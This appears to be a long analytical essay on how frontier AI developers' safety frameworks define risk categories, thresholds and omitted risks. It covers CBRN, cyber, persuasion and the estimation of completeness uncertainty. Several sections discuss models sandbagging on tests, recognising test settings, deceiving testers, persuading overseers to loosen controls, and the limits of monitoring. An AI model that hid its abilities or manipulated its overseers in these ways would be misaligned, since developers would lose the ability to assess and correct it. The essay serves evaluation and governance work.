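OpenAI took AI self-improvement out of its old "model autonomy" category partly because it posed a distinct risk of rapid acceleration, and partly because it required different tests from long-range autonomy or autonomous replication. The split also let OpenAI set a binding threshold for self-improvement without either waiting for the other two threat models to mature or setting thresholds for abilities it did not think it understood.

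Splitting a category can leave a danger that neither new category covers. OpenAI's research entry for autonomous replication covers only severe harm that a model could cause without using capabilities from the Tracked Categories. A model that combined fairly good hacking with fairly good self-maintenance might not qualify under that entry, and its hacking might still be below the High threshold. Whoever splits a category should therefore keep at least one threat model that involves capabilities from both new categories, and test it from start to finish.

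Cyber could be split too. Karnofsky has one tripwire for cyber operations in general and another for discovering vulnerabilities. OpenAI puts both in a single High threshold, which a model reaches if it can do either one. Google's only cyber threshold refers to uplift with high-impact attacks and doesn't distinguish between the two.

If both abilities trigger the same safeguards, the "or" produces the same result as two separate categories with less paperwork. The argument for splitting them is that they may need different safeguards. Software companies need models that find flaws so they can fix them, and a developer might give them supervised access to that ability. Far fewer customers have a legitimate use for a model that runs an entire intrusion against a well-defended target. The two abilities also help different attackers. A government hacking unit already has skilled operators and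 would gain most from a supply of unknown flaws, whereas the five criminals have neither. Even with a single threshold, a developer should publish which half of it the model met.

One category can also contain two threat models that need different protection. OpenAI's cyber entry covers both people who misuse the model and a model that combines hacking with long-range autonomy to get past OpenAI's own technical controls. OpenAI warns that getting past these controls could compromise its ability to track and mitigate every other risk. At the High level it therefore requires safeguards against misuse before external release, and safeguards against misalignment before large-scale internal use. According to the forum post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, cyber is the only category that triggers safeguards against misalignment, which is true of the three Tracked Categories taken alone.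 If a model also has long-range autonomy, OpenAI plans to require a report on misalignment safeguards whenever the model is High or Critical in any of the three.

### Joining AI research with misalignment

Google did the opposite in version 3.1 of its framework, moving misalignment from a separate, exploratory domain to a joint heading with machine learning research. A member of GovAI, a research centre for AI governance, suggests in *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* that the two risks presumably have similar threat models and need similar mitigations.

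Google's text supports this reading. Google calls research ability a risk factor that cuts across misuse, misalignment and structural risks. It puts the stealth and situational awareness level at the bottom, where misalignment risks may begin, and the research levels above it, where those risks may become severe. Google also groups research ability with misalignment when it sets safeguards. It requires deployment safeguards for both before external release and before high-risk internal use, because a model could do this kind of damage while used only inside the company. For biology, hacking and manipulation, it requires them only before external release.

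It would be misleading to treat these levels as a scale of one ability, because a model might speed up research enormously but be very bad at hiding anything, or the reverse. Google avoids this problem by defining each level separately, so a model can reach one of the research levels without first meeting the criteria for stealth.

One rule could produce both OpenAI's split and Google's merger, even though they look like opposite policies. A developer can group capabilities under one heading when the same safeguards work against them, and give them separate thresholds when they need separate tests. Google followed both parts of the rule with misalignment and machine learning research. The second part mainly explains OpenAI's division of model autonomy.

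### Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons

Google and the EU Code use a single heading for all four kinds of weapon, while OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and xAI pair biological weapons with chemical ones.

OpenAI puts biology and chemistry in one category and builds safeguards for both. Because biological weapons could do more damage, it prioritises biological tests and uses their results as indicators for the whole category. The greater potential damage justifies putting more effort into biology, but it doesn't show that a biological test will detect chemical ability. If a future model became dangerous in chemistry first, perhaps because its developer had trained it heavily on industrial chemistry, biological tests could miss the danger. A small set of chemical tests would show whether the two abilities rise together.

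OpenAI's other pair, nuclear and radiological weapons, has a similar problem. The scarcity of fissile material makes a nuclear threat less likely, but it doesn't limit radiological weapons, which spread radioactive material without a nuclear explosion. OpenAI acknowledges that the two risks are distinct and prioritizes nuclear research because the harm would be greater. Its case for not setting a radiological threshold probably depends more on severity, since a single device would be unlikely to kill thousands of people.

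Google's broad heading avoids these questions of status, but it creates a problem for testing. Its threshold refers to uplift in "reference scenarios", and an assessor needs at least one scenario for each of the four kinds of weapon to cover everything the heading includes. An average score across the four would be useless, because a model could do badly on three of them and still help someone carry out a catastrophic attack with the fourth.

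### Deception, sandbagging and situational awareness

Deception here means leading people to believe something false about what a model has done, can do or intends to do. Sandbagging means deliberately underperforming on a test. A model needs some situational awareness to sandbag only on tests, because otherwise it would have to underperform for ordinary users too.

These abilities can distort results in both directions. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) point out in *EvalDetectBench* that a model may underperform on a capability test, or may cheat by exploiting its knowledge that the task is a test. On a test of propensity, a model may behave well because it believes people are watching, or badly because it has worked out that its actions in a simulation have no consequences. An assessor therefore can't correct for test recognition by adding the same safety margin to every score.

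Li and colleagues, who include researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, measured how well 12 models distinguish tests from real use. They collected 413 records of evaluations and 333 of real deployments, covering chat and longer tasks with tools. They showed the models these records, asked up to five questions about whether each one came from a test, and combined the answers into a score. Their main measure is the chance that a randomly chosen test gets a higher score than a randomly chosen piece of real use, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect model.

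The results ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, with Claude Opus 4.6 at the top. The newest model tested did best in each of the three commercial families (Anthropic, OpenAI and Google). Anthropic's models rose from 0.76 to 0.89 and OpenAI's from 0.78 to 0.83. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) had already said in February that it had become more common for models to distinguish test settings from deployment and to exploit loopholes in evaluations, and concluded that dangerous capabilities could go undetected before release.

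The exact numbers deserve some caution because they depend on the choice of questions and on which model wrote the deployment records. A set of questions that works well for one model can leave another close to chance. In a separate experiment with six models, the choice of model to write the records accounted for about 11% of the variation in scores and could change the six models' ranking. Li and colleagues corrected for both effects as far as they could. The models in that experiment were good at ranking records, but they also answered "test" for about half of the records that came from real use. A model that underperformed whenever it judged that it was being tested might therefore do poor work for many real customers, and its developer might notice.

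The bigger limitation is that Li and colleagues measured an ability. A model that answers correctly when asked whether it is in a test may never consider the question unprompted, or may consider it and behave no differently. Other work they review gives some evidence on both points. Anthropic reported that spoken or written signs of test awareness rose from 20% to 80% during the training of Claude Sonnet 4.5. Several groups altered the internal activity associated with test awareness in various models and found that safety-relevant behaviour changed. So test awareness affects behaviour in at least some models, but this is far from showing that models commonly sandbag on tests of weapons knowledge.

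Sandbagging can make a clean result much less reassuring even if it is fairly unlikely. Suppose an assessor thinks there is a 20% chance that a model has a dangerous ability, and the test detects the ability nine times in ten when a model tries its best. If the test never gives a false alarm, a clean result reduces the 20% to about 2.4%. If there is also a 30% chance that a model with the ability would recognise the test and hide it, a clean result reduces the 20% only to about 8.5%. A positive result is unaffected in this example, since a model can't demonstrate an ability it doesn't have. The errors are also likely to occur together, because a model that hides its skill in biology may well hide its skill in hacking too. Clean results in five categories are then much less reassuring than five independent pieces of evidence would be.

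### How OpenAI and Google treat these abilities

OpenAI effectively treats sandbagging as a condition on every result, though it doesn't call it one. If a model sandbags, OpenAI plans to use a better test or a cautious upper estimate, either of which changes the result in the affected category. OpenAI treats undermining safeguards similarly, except that this affects the evidence about safeguards. If a model is High or Critical in any Tracked Category, OpenAI's argument that its safeguards are adequate must still hold given any deceptive ability or tendency the testers have found.

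This is the right form, but OpenAI doesn't say how to work out the upper estimate or how much evidence of sandbagging is enough to require one. An assessor who waits for proof may wait a long time, because successful sandbagging looks exactly like inability. A better trigger would be the model's ability to recognise the test, since testers can measure that without catching the model sandbagging.

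Google treats stealth and situational awareness more like a category. When a model reaches a set level of these abilities, Google periodically assesses misalignment risk, covering risky internal uses as well as public release. If the risk from internal use is unacceptable, it adds safeguards such as monitoring the model's written reasoning. These abilities therefore have a threshold and a prescribed response, which OpenAI's research entries lack. But the response doesn't include re-examining the model's scores in biology or hacking, which an assessor has good reason to do when a model is stealthy.

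The GovAI post criticises the definition as vague and says it is unclear which tests would show that a model has reached the level. It calls this arguably the most important of Google's lower thresholds to get right. Another problem is that Google may accept the risk if it judges a model very unlikely to have the harmful propensities involved. Part of the evidence for that judgement would normally come from propensity tests, and models with high situational awareness are the most able to distort those tests, so the judgement is only as reliable as the evidence that doesn't depend on the model being unaware of the test.

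In August 2026, OpenAI introduced a monitoring system whose detectors inspect a model's internal activity as it works and pass suspicious cases to more thorough automated investigators. The system covers training runs and, for Astra, all internal and external use that involves tools. If both formal tests and ordinary work are monitored, it is much harder for a model to behave differently in the two without being detected. An assessor could reasonably require evidence from such monitoring before accepting a clean test result from any model that is good at recognising tests.

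### Whether one general index could replace the list

These decisions about categories would matter less if dangerous capabilities increased together. One general index could then trigger every safeguard and also cover capabilities nobody had thought to list.

There is good evidence that ordinary capabilities rise together. In *One Capability or Many?*, Zhu (2026) analysed 96 configurations of frontier models from a public leaderboard, all with scores on the same 12 benchmarks. Every pair of benchmarks was positively correlated, with an average correlation of 0.79. Zhu then used factor analysis, which looks for a few hidden variables behind many scores, and found that one general factor accounted for 74.5% of the variation that the benchmarks shared. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found that a single factor explained 75% of the variation across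 156 models and 10 benchmarks. These two results are not fully independent, because both use data from Artificial Analysis. But an older study of 591 models, which Zhu reviews, found a similar average correlation of 0.73.

Some of this correlation exists because newer models beat older ones at almost everything. Release date accounts for about half the variation in Zhu's general factor. When Zhu adjusted for date, the factor's share fell from 74.5% to 59.6%, although the uncertainty range includes no fall. An assessor can use the trend to forecast roughly when models will become dangerous, but it is less useful for predicting how two models released in the same month will differ.

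Researchers also disagree about how many separate abilities there are. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2026) describes an earlier study that found three factors (language modelling, comprehension and reasoning) and an average correlation of only 0.56. Another study in Zhu's review found eight factors. The number depends partly on the statistical rule for deciding when a factor is real and partly on which benchmarks researchers include. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* interprets its single factor partly as a limitation of current benchmarks, many of which measure the same thing.

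Even people who build general indexes don't claim that one number is enough. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) combined many benchmarks into a single capability scale that predicts individual scores well, but they write that one model may be better at coding and another at understanding images. A related analysis of nearly the same data found a second dimension, nicknamed "Claudiness", that combines strong coding with weak vision and mathematics. Bengio and colleagues likewise describe systems that answer expert-level science questions but struggle to count the objects in a picture. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) reports a correlation of only 0.04 between a coding benchmark and a test of hard general knowledge, even though one factor explained 90% of the variation in its main set of 19 models. That correlation may be based on as few as five models,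 so it shows very little by itself.

How much this unevenness matters depends on how accurately an index would have to predict a dangerous capability. Zhu predicted a model's score on each of four benchmarks of professional and agentic work from its average on the other eleven. The average explained 77% of the variation, and a version with three factors explained 81%. (With some prediction methods, the single average did better than several factors, but those methods were less accurate overall.) Predictions from the single average were still typically off by nearly half the usual spread between models (one standard deviation).

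That error is a serious problem for a safety threshold. Suppose hacking ability were as predictable as those four benchmarks, and a developer set its trigger at the index score where the average model becomes dangerous at hacking. About half of models would become dangerous before reaching the trigger. To catch 95% of models before they became dangerous, the developer would have to set the trigger about 0.8 standard deviations lower, assuming normally distributed errors. It would then apply its strictest safeguards for every category at once to many models that were nowhere near dangerous.

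Zhu's benchmarks cover academic knowledge, coding, long documents, instruction following and professional work, but not weapons assistance, persuasion or stealth. Hacking may well be less predictable than the abilities they cover, and other dangerous capabilities less predictable still. My guess is that hacking follows coding ability fairly closely. Biology ability could diverge from general ability more easily, because a developer can leave dangerous material out of the training data or train a specialist model almost entirely on it.

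A general index is more useful alongside the list. Google already uses general benchmarks for screening, and an index could also help detect sandbagging. If a model's coding and reasoning scores predict strong hacking ability but its hacking score is very low, testers have a reason to recheck the result, for example with a different form of the test. Models with uneven abilities would cause some false alarms, and the check would miss a model that underperformed proportionally on every test.

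## How an omitted category changes the risk estimate

An omitted category matters most when a model has passed every test on the list and the developer is deciding whether to release it. Under Google's rule for accepting such a model, a danger outside the list doesn't affect the decision, so its risk in effect counts as zero.

Google's critical levels are only "one important component" of the decision, and staff keep looking for other domains that might produce significant or severe harm. Someone at the company could therefore object to a release because of an unlisted danger, but they would probably have no test result to support the objection, and the framework would not require anyone to wait for one. Google also sets alert thresholds that flag a model before it reaches a critical level, but only for listed capabilities.

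Omitting a capability from a threat model counts its risk as zero, which is harmless if the risk is tiny and the capability doesn't affect other dangers. But a capability that poses little direct risk can still make a listed danger much more likely.

### A worked example

Suppose an assessor wants to know the chance that a model contributes to at least one severe harm within a year. If the paths to harm are independent, meaning that success on one doesn't change the chance of success on another, the formula is:

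total risk = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ)

Each p is the probability that one path ends in severe harm in a given year. Each bracket is the probability that the path does not, and the product is the probability that none of them does. When the p values are small, the total probability of severe harm is slightly less than their sum.

All the figures in this example are invented. The yearly risk is 1% from the biological path, 1.5% from loss of control, and 0.5% from direct manipulation, such as a campaign that provokes deadly violence. The cyber path is the attack on the electricity companies. Without persuasion, the attackers have a 20% chance of gaining access to the operators' networks and then a 10% chance of completing the remaining steps, so the cyber risk is 2%. If a model can talk technicians into giving up passwords, the chance of access rises to 50% and the cyber risk rises to 5%.

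The table shows five ways to treat persuasion. The biological and loss-of-control figures are the same in every row.

| Treatment of persuasion | Cyber | Persuasion category | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignored altogether | 2% | None | 4.4% |
| Own category, direct path only | 2% | 0.5% | 4.9% |
| Step in the cyber test, no category | 5% | None | 7.4% |
| Step in the cyber test, plus a category for the direct path | 5% | 0.5% | 7.8% |
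| As above, with the extra cyber risk counted again under persuasion | 5% | 3.5% | 10.6% |

The correct total is 7.8%. An assessor who ignores persuasion gets 4.4% and misses more than two-fifths of the risk. Adding the direct risk from persuasion raises the estimate only to 4.9%, because most of the error comes from persuasion's effect on hacking. So an assessor could be right that persuasion is a minor danger by itself and still badly underestimate the total. If the developer refuses to release any model with a yearly risk above 5%, this model fails only when the assessor includes that effect on hacking.

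Omitting a category can also lead an assessor to overlook useful safeguards. Suppose the grid operators told their technicians to hang up on anyone who asks for a password and ring back on a known number, and this brought the chance of access back down to 20%. The total would fall from 7.8% to 4.9%, whereas eliminating the biological risk would only lower it to 6.9%. An assessor who had ignored persuasion would calculate no benefit from the call-back rule.

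Assessors can avoid most of this error without giving persuasion its own category. If the cyber testers already let the model phone and email people while posing as a colleague, they will measure the 50% directly, and dropping the separate category lowers the estimate only from 7.8% to 7.4%. But this works only for the paths where somebody runs such a test. Suppose persuasion also raised the biological risk from 1% to 2%, because the model could talk a laboratory supplier out of checking a customer. The correct total would then be 8.8%, but an assessor who tested persuasion only in the cyber path would still report 7.4%.

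The 10.6% in the last row is too high because the assessor counts the extra three points twice, under cyber because they come from cyberattacks and under persuasion because persuasion made those attacks possible. Overstating the total can also do harm, by delaying a useful model or sending safety staff to the wrong problem. The simplest way to prevent double counting is to assign each complete route to one row of the table, usually according to the harm at the end, and to record the capabilities it uses in a separate column.

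### Correlated paths

The formula assumes that the four paths are independent, but one event could open several of them. A thief who stole the model's weights could sell copies to both hackers and terrorists. The psychologists Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein describe a case from nuclear power in *Facts vs. Fears* (1980). At the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama, the cables for the safety systems ran too close together, and a single fire damaged all five emergency core cooling systems.

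If the paths are correlated, so that disasters tend to happen in the same years, the chance of at least one disaster in a year is smaller. In the extreme case, the other three disasters happen only in years when the cyberattack does, and the total is 5%, the cyber risk alone. If no two disasters happened in the same year, the total would be 8%, the sum of the four risks, so the independent figure of 7.8% is close to the top of the range. The expected number of disasters is 0.08 a year in every case, so correlation concentrates the same number of disasters in fewer and much worse years.

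Correlation between the steps of one path makes the path more likely to succeed. Multiplying 20% by 10% is correct only if a model that is unusually good at gaining access is no better than average at the rest of the attack. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) report in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* that most current models of AI risk make a similar assumption, usually without grounds. They point out that an AI model that is useful for writing malware is probably also useful for evading detection.

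The effect can be large. Suppose the assessor can't tell whether a model is strong or weak at this kind of work and considers the two equally likely. A strong model has a 35% chance of gaining access and then an 18% chance of finishing the attack, while a weak one has chances of 5% and 2%. The averages are still 20% and 10%, which multiply to 2%, but the actual chance of a completed attack is 3.2%. Likewise, if an omitted capability such as long-range planning helps with many steps, an assessor who adds a small allowance to each step separately will underestimate its effect on the whole attack.

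### How people judge incomplete lists

An assessor who knows a list is incomplete could add an allowance for whatever it omits. Experiments on fault trees, diagrams that sort the ways something can go wrong into branches, suggest that people make this allowance too small.

In *Fault Trees* (1978), Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein used a fault tree for a car that fails to start. Ninety-three people saw the full tree, which had six named causes (battery, starting system, fuel system, ignition system, engine and mischief) and a seventh branch for all other problems. They estimated how many of every 100 starting failures belonged to each branch. Two other groups did the same with trees that lacked three of the named branches. The instructions warned all of them that the named causes probably didn't cover every possibility. The researchers later repeated the study with professional mechanics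 who averaged about 15 years of experience.

If people noticed what was missing, they would move the deleted branches' share into "other". The expected share is therefore the total that the full-tree group gave to "other" and the deleted branches. The table uses figures from Slovic and colleagues' 1980 account.

| Group | People | Deleted branches | Share given to "other" | Expected share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
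| Students | 93 | None | 7.8% | |
| Students | 29 | Starting, ignition, mischief | 14.0% | 46.8% |
| Students | 26 | Battery, fuel, engine | 22.7% | 61.1% |
| Mechanics | 13 | None | 6.0% | |
| Mechanics | 16 | Starting, ignition, mischief | 21.5% | 44.1% |

Slovic and colleagues describe the mechanics as almost as insensitive to the deletions as ordinary people, but in their data the mechanics did somewhat better. The mechanics moved about 41% of the missing share into "other", compared with 16% for the students who saw the same shortened tree. The groups of mechanics were too small to support a firm conclusion about that difference, and even the mechanics left more than half of the missing share out of "other".

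In a second study, people who saw a shortened tree also judged starting failures of all kinds to be less likely. This result matters most for risk assessment because the shorter list not only changed how people divided the total but also lowered their estimate of it.

Lists can also lead people to overestimate a risk. Fischhoff and colleagues found that people judged a cause more important when it was presented as two branches instead of one. OpenAI's division of model autonomy into three entries could similarly make autonomy look riskier to readers without any new evidence.

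The researchers compared one group's estimates with another's, not with repair records. They showed that the estimate depends on which categories are listed, but they did not show whether people with the short trees estimated too low, people with the full tree estimated too high, or both.

Another possible explanation is that participants reasonably gave "other" a small share because they trusted the diagram's designer to include the main causes. Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tested this by varying how credible the cover story was. They also asked people to generate causes, to see which came to mind, and to sort causes into categories, to see which were ambiguous. They could trace none of the underestimation to credibility. The main problem was that people didn't think of the missing causes, and ambiguity made it worse when a cause could fit more than one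 branch.

The ambiguity finding makes the original result look a little less alarming. If a vandal disconnects the battery, one person may file the failure under "battery" and another under "mischief", but neither has forgotten it. Similarly, an assessor without a persuasion category may put the phone call to the technician under hacking. Before concluding that a short list has missed a danger, a reviewer should check whether the danger appears under another heading.

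Support theory, which the psychologists Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler published in 1994, explains why naming things changes estimates. According to the theory, people judge the probability of a description, not of the underlying event. Each description has some support, meaning the strength of the evidence that it brings to mind, and the judged probability that A is true rather than B is:

P(A rather than B) = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B))

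Here s(A) and s(B) are the support for descriptions A and B. Breaking a description into named parts generally increases its total support, because people think of possibilities they would have overlooked or imagine them more vividly. In an invented example, the listed dangers have a support of 90 and "other dangers" has 10, so the assessor puts 10% of the risk outside the list. If the assessor replaces "other dangers" with "persuasion, resource acquisition or other dangers", and each of the three has a support of 8, the share rises to 24 out of 114, or 21%, though the model hasn't changed.

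Support theory predicts that the longer description will get the higher estimate, but it doesn't establish which estimate is closer to the truth. A long list of vivid scenarios might easily produce a figure that is too high. The best check is an estimate that doesn't depend on the list. Slovic and colleagues mention that about one new dam in 300 fails when its reservoir is first filled. That figure includes every cause of failure, even those the engineers never considered. Frontier AI has no equivalent record of catastrophes, so assessors need another way to deal with what they have left out.

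### Completeness uncertainty in nuclear risk assessment

Nuclear regulators call this problem completeness uncertainty and have a procedure for part of it. A probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) of a reactor starts from events such as the loss of outside power, follows the equipment failures and human errors that could come next, and estimates how often these sequences would damage the core. *Guidance on the Treatment of Uncertainties Associated with PRAs in Risk-Informed Decisionmaking* (Drouin, Gilbertson and colleagues, 2017), written for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, distinguishes three kinds of uncertainty that come from lack of knowledge. Parameter uncertainty is about the numbers, such as how often a pump fails. Model uncertainty is about how to represent something, such as the behaviour of a pump's seals when they lose cooling. Completeness uncertainty is about contributors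 to risk that the assessment leaves out.

Some of these omissions are deliberate. A nuclear plant's analysts might leave out earthquakes, or accidents that happen while the reactor is shut down. They may lack the staff to model them, believe they add negligible risk, or have no agreed method, as with ageing equipment and the way an organization is run. Other omissions are unknown because nobody has recognised the failure mechanism.

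When analysts know about a gap that matters for a decision, the guidance gives them two options. They can extend the assessment to include the missing item, or they can use a conservative or bounding analysis, with deliberately pessimistic assumptions, to show that the item could not contribute significantly to the risk.

A bounding analysis of the invented example needs no persuasion test. The assessor assumes that the model is perfectly persuasive and always gains access to the operators' networks. The cyber risk is then 10%, because the attackers still have to complete the remaining steps. The total risk rises from 4.4% to 12.2%, not counting direct manipulation. That increase isn't negligible, so the assessor has to measure persuasion. But if the attackers could already gain access 95% of the time by other means, perfect persuasion would add only half a percentage point to the cyber risk,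 and the assessor could reasonably leave persuasion out of that path.

This would be an easy way to screen candidates for a list of AI capability categories, because it takes some arithmetic and no new evaluation. It works best for a capability that contributes to a step in a known path, since that step can't succeed more than 100% of the time and the other steps still limit the harm. It works less well for the direct path, because the assessor can't assume that a perfectly persuasive model would cause a catastrophe every year. The upper limit has to come from a separate argument about how people and institutions would respond.

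Nobody can do a bounding analysis for an unidentified danger. Drouin and colleagues leave unknown omissions to other methods, such as safety margins, which require a result well below the acceptable limit. They also recommend monitoring, feedback and corrective action after the decision. An AI developer with a 5% limit might refuse to release any model whose listed risks total more than 2.5%. The model in the example, at 4.4%, would then fail even if nobody had thought of persuasion. Choosing the margin is difficult because the size of the omitted risks can't be inferred from the list.

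The nuclear industry had this difficulty from the beginning. The Reactor Safety Study of 1975 was the first large-scale attempt to estimate the probability of a reactor catastrophe with fault trees and event trees. According to Slovic and colleagues, a review committee concluded in 1978 that the study had understated its margins of error, though the committee couldn't say by how much. A reactor is an easier case than an AI model because, as Jackson and colleagues point out, engineers can specify most of a reactor's failure modes in advance, whereas a general-purpose model works in open-ended settings and may fail in ways that are hard to list.

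### Unmodelled routes in quantitative AI risk models

Since 2025, several research groups have tried to replace capability thresholds with estimates of risk. In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) describe a method developed at SaferAI, an AI risk management organization. They begin by listing attackers, targets and types of attack, which give 560 combinations in their cyber example. They drop implausible combinations, such as amateur hackers attacking well-guarded defence systems, and favour scenarios with historical precedents. They also include some novel scenarios and look for ones where AI would improve the quality of attacks or greatly increase their number.

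For each scenario, researchers estimate the number of attackers, the attempts each makes per year, the chance of success at each stage, and the damage from a successful attack. A companion paper, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), applies the method to nine scenarios, which its researchers refined over several rounds with four cybersecurity experts. Nine scenarios would be less than 2% of 560 combinations. They presumably account for a much larger share of the risk, since the researchers picked them for their importance, but nobody knows how large.

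Omissions can also occur inside a scenario. Murray and colleagues recognise that dividing a stage into smaller parts can leave out some of the ways it might succeed. An expert estimating whether a government hacking team will gain access can allow for bribery, a stolen laptop or a persuasive phone call. If the questions cover only phishing emails and software flaws, the estimate omits these other routes. The researchers therefore avoid dividing a stage when the division would add more error than it removes.

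This is a sensible rule, but the fault-tree experiments give some reason to doubt that experts make a large enough mental allowance. The mechanics had a branch for all other problems and still assigned it less than half of the expected share. A broad question is safest when there are records of how often the whole stage succeeds, as there are for the failure rate of new dams. Murray and colleagues say they typically stop dividing a stage when such records exist.

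Their check on expert reviewers has a related weakness. They gave one cybersecurity expert a scenario with 12 probabilities, three of which they had falsified along with the reasons for them. He objected to all three. This is encouraging, but the check involved only one person and tested whether he could spot a wrong number. Deleting an entire route from a scenario and counting how many reviewers notice would be more informative about omissions.

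The method can account for interactions between capabilities. Murray and colleagues note that a capability may be below the level of concern by itself but reach it when combined with another capability or extra access. They also leave out steps that would repeat an earlier cause of failure, to avoid counting that cause twice.

A Bayesian network can represent interactions. It is a diagram in which arrows show which variables affect which others, with a table of probabilities for each variable. In the electricity example, an arrow would run from persuasion to access, and the table for access would give a 20% chance if the model is unpersuasive and 50% if it is persuasive. An assessor who thought the two cases equally likely would estimate a 35% chance of access and a cyber risk of 3.5%. Test results would then move the risk estimate towards 2% or 5%.

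*The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) discusses these networks as an improvement on simpler cyber risk methods and notes that attacks can spread between connected systems. But the tables quickly become unwieldy, since a variable with ten yes-or-no causes needs probabilities for 1,024 combinations. A network also can't represent the effect of a capability that nobody put in the diagram.

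Jackson and colleagues held a workshop with 22 experts in AI safety, cybersecurity, risk modelling and governance, and concluded that many current methods may give only a lower bound on the risk. This is because the chosen scenarios are a fraction of all the possible ones, and there is no objective standard for when a set of scenarios is sufficient. In cybersecurity, modellers can check their scenarios against MITRE ATT&CK, a shared catalogue of attackers' methods. No equivalent exists for CBRN weapons, harmful manipulation or loss of control, so omissions are probably harder to find there.

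Omitting a route lowers a risk estimate, but other mistakes can raise it. An assessor who omits one route, counts another twice and uses pessimistic figures for a third could end up above or below the true risk. It is therefore safer to call a set of scenarios incomplete than to call its total a lower bound.

Jackson and colleagues recommend building several models with different structures and comparing them, as climate scientists and epidemiologists do. If the models agree, confidence in the result increases. Comparing models protects well against a badly chosen structure, but much less well against a shared omission. Three teams that all ignored persuasion could agree on 4.4% and be wrong for the same reason. The comparison would be more useful if each team drew up its scenarios before seeing the others'.

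They also argue that a lower bound cannot show that a model is safe but is still useful for comparing safeguards. The first claim is clearly right. The second holds only if including the missing routes would not change the ranking of the safeguards. In the electricity example it would, because the call-back rule lowers the risk estimate by 2.9 percentage points in the full calculation but has no effect in the one without persuasion.

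An assessor with an incomplete model can still report it honestly. In the example, the assessor would publish 4.4% as the risk from the listed routes, name persuasion as a known omission, and include the 12.2% from the bounding analysis alongside the 4.4%. A developer with a 5% limit would then have to test persuasion before releasing the model, or explain why the pessimistic 12.2% figure is wrong.

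## Persuasion and manipulation

In the hypothetical electricity example, persuasion does most of its damage through a phone call to one technician, while public debate about persuasive AI is mostly about elections. People who disagree about whether persuasion should have its own category may therefore have different dangers in mind.

Persuasion is any attempt to change what someone believes or does. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar et al., 2026) treats manipulation as harmful persuasion that bypasses a person's reasoning, for example by exploiting a bias or misrepresenting the facts. Under this definition, giving voters a large volume of accurate facts that favour one candidate is persuasion but not manipulation, though it could be just as effective at swinging an election.

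The heading covers three threat models:

1. Mass influence: a government, campaign or company uses a model to shift the views of a large population, which changes an election result or sets off unrest.
2. Individual manipulation: a model steers someone into a harmful decision in a high-stakes setting, such as an investment or a medical choice.
3. The insider route: a model persuades someone with access to do one thing that another attack needs. The technician gives up a password, a laboratory supplier skips a check on a customer, or an employee of an AI company loosens the controls on the model itself.

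An election campaign depends on its average effect across everyone it reaches, and on whether that effect lasts until polling day. An attacker who needs one password can keep calling technicians until one gives in. If each call has a 3% chance of working and nobody warns the other technicians, the chance that at least one of fifty calls works is about 78%. Manipulating an individual can ruin that person, but it meets most frameworks' severity threshold only if a model does it to an enormous number of people.

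### Why OpenAI dropped the category

Under OpenAI's 2023 framework, a model reached the Critical level for persuasion if its content could convince almost anyone to act on a belief that goes against their natural interest. Mowshowitz quotes this definition in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* and describes the High level as roughly the skill of a "country-wide change agent".

When OpenAI removed persuasion in April 2025, it said the risks did not fit its definition of severe harm and that many of them needed society-wide solutions. It pointed to its work with C2PA, a body that sets standards for recording where digital content came from, and to its support for state bills on the same subject in Florida and California. It also bans using its products for political campaigning and lobbying.

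This argument is reasonable for public opinion. Opinion usually moves slowly, opponents respond, and an influence operation has to hold thousands of conversations, which leaves evidence that investigators can look for. A test before release can't show who will use a model or how many people will listen to it.

The evidence on labelling is less helpful to OpenAI. In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) had one chatbot introduce itself as a human and another as an AI, and found no difference in how much they changed people's views on immigration. If voters discount an argument so little when they know an AI made it, records of where content came from will help investigators more than they protect voters.

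OpenAI didn't say which of its five criteria persuasion fails. The only technical explanation Mowshowitz could find is the rule that harm must be instantaneous or irremediable. He accepts the rule's purpose, since a harm that society can deal with after it starts is less urgent. But he thinks persuasion may be impossible to stop once it starts, because the people who would have to stop it have been persuaded not to. A model at the old Critical level could presumably convince its own testers, and perhaps other AI systems, that it was nowhere near Critical. He objects that OpenAI is treating the danger as mundane and reversible because it is so today, although a preparedness framework is meant to look further ahead. He would have kept persuasion at least as a Research Category.

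His argument is weakest as a description of current models, since no model in the experiments below comes close to being able to convince almost anyone of anything. It is much better as an argument about where to set a threshold, because a developer has to define the dangerous level before a model reaches it, and in this case has an unusual reason not to wait.

Political harm can also be hard to reverse without any such superhuman ability. If chatbots sway enough voters in the last week of a campaign to change the result, the winner still governs for years, even if all of those voters have changed back within months. The severity is uncertain because the damage depends on what the winner does, and nobody can convert that into deaths or dollars in advance. This uncertainty is probably a better reason than reversibility for leaving elections out of OpenAI's framework.

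Harmful manipulation returned in May 2026 as an exploratory entry in the compliance document. OpenAI's preferred safeguard is monitoring after release, which suits a long influence operation on its own platform. Monitoring is less suited to attempts to manipulate an insider, because a technician can give up a password in ten minutes, before anyone has reviewed the conversation.

### Google DeepMind's level and Karnofsky's threshold

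Google DeepMind, by contrast, added a Critical Capability Level for harmful manipulation five months after OpenAI removed its persuasion category. Flynn, King and Dragan (2025) announced the level in *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* and described it as putting into practice the company's earlier research on how generative AI manipulates people. The level applies to changes that a model brings about in high-stakes contexts "over the course of interactions with the model".

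That phrase narrows the level considerably. *Protecting people from harmful manipulation* (King, 2026) calls the level exploratory and says it covers direct interactions between people and AI. It would cover a chatbot that talks a million savers into a bad investment, but apparently not a model that writes posts for a million fake accounts. The insider route might count as a high-stakes context, but neither announcement mentions it.

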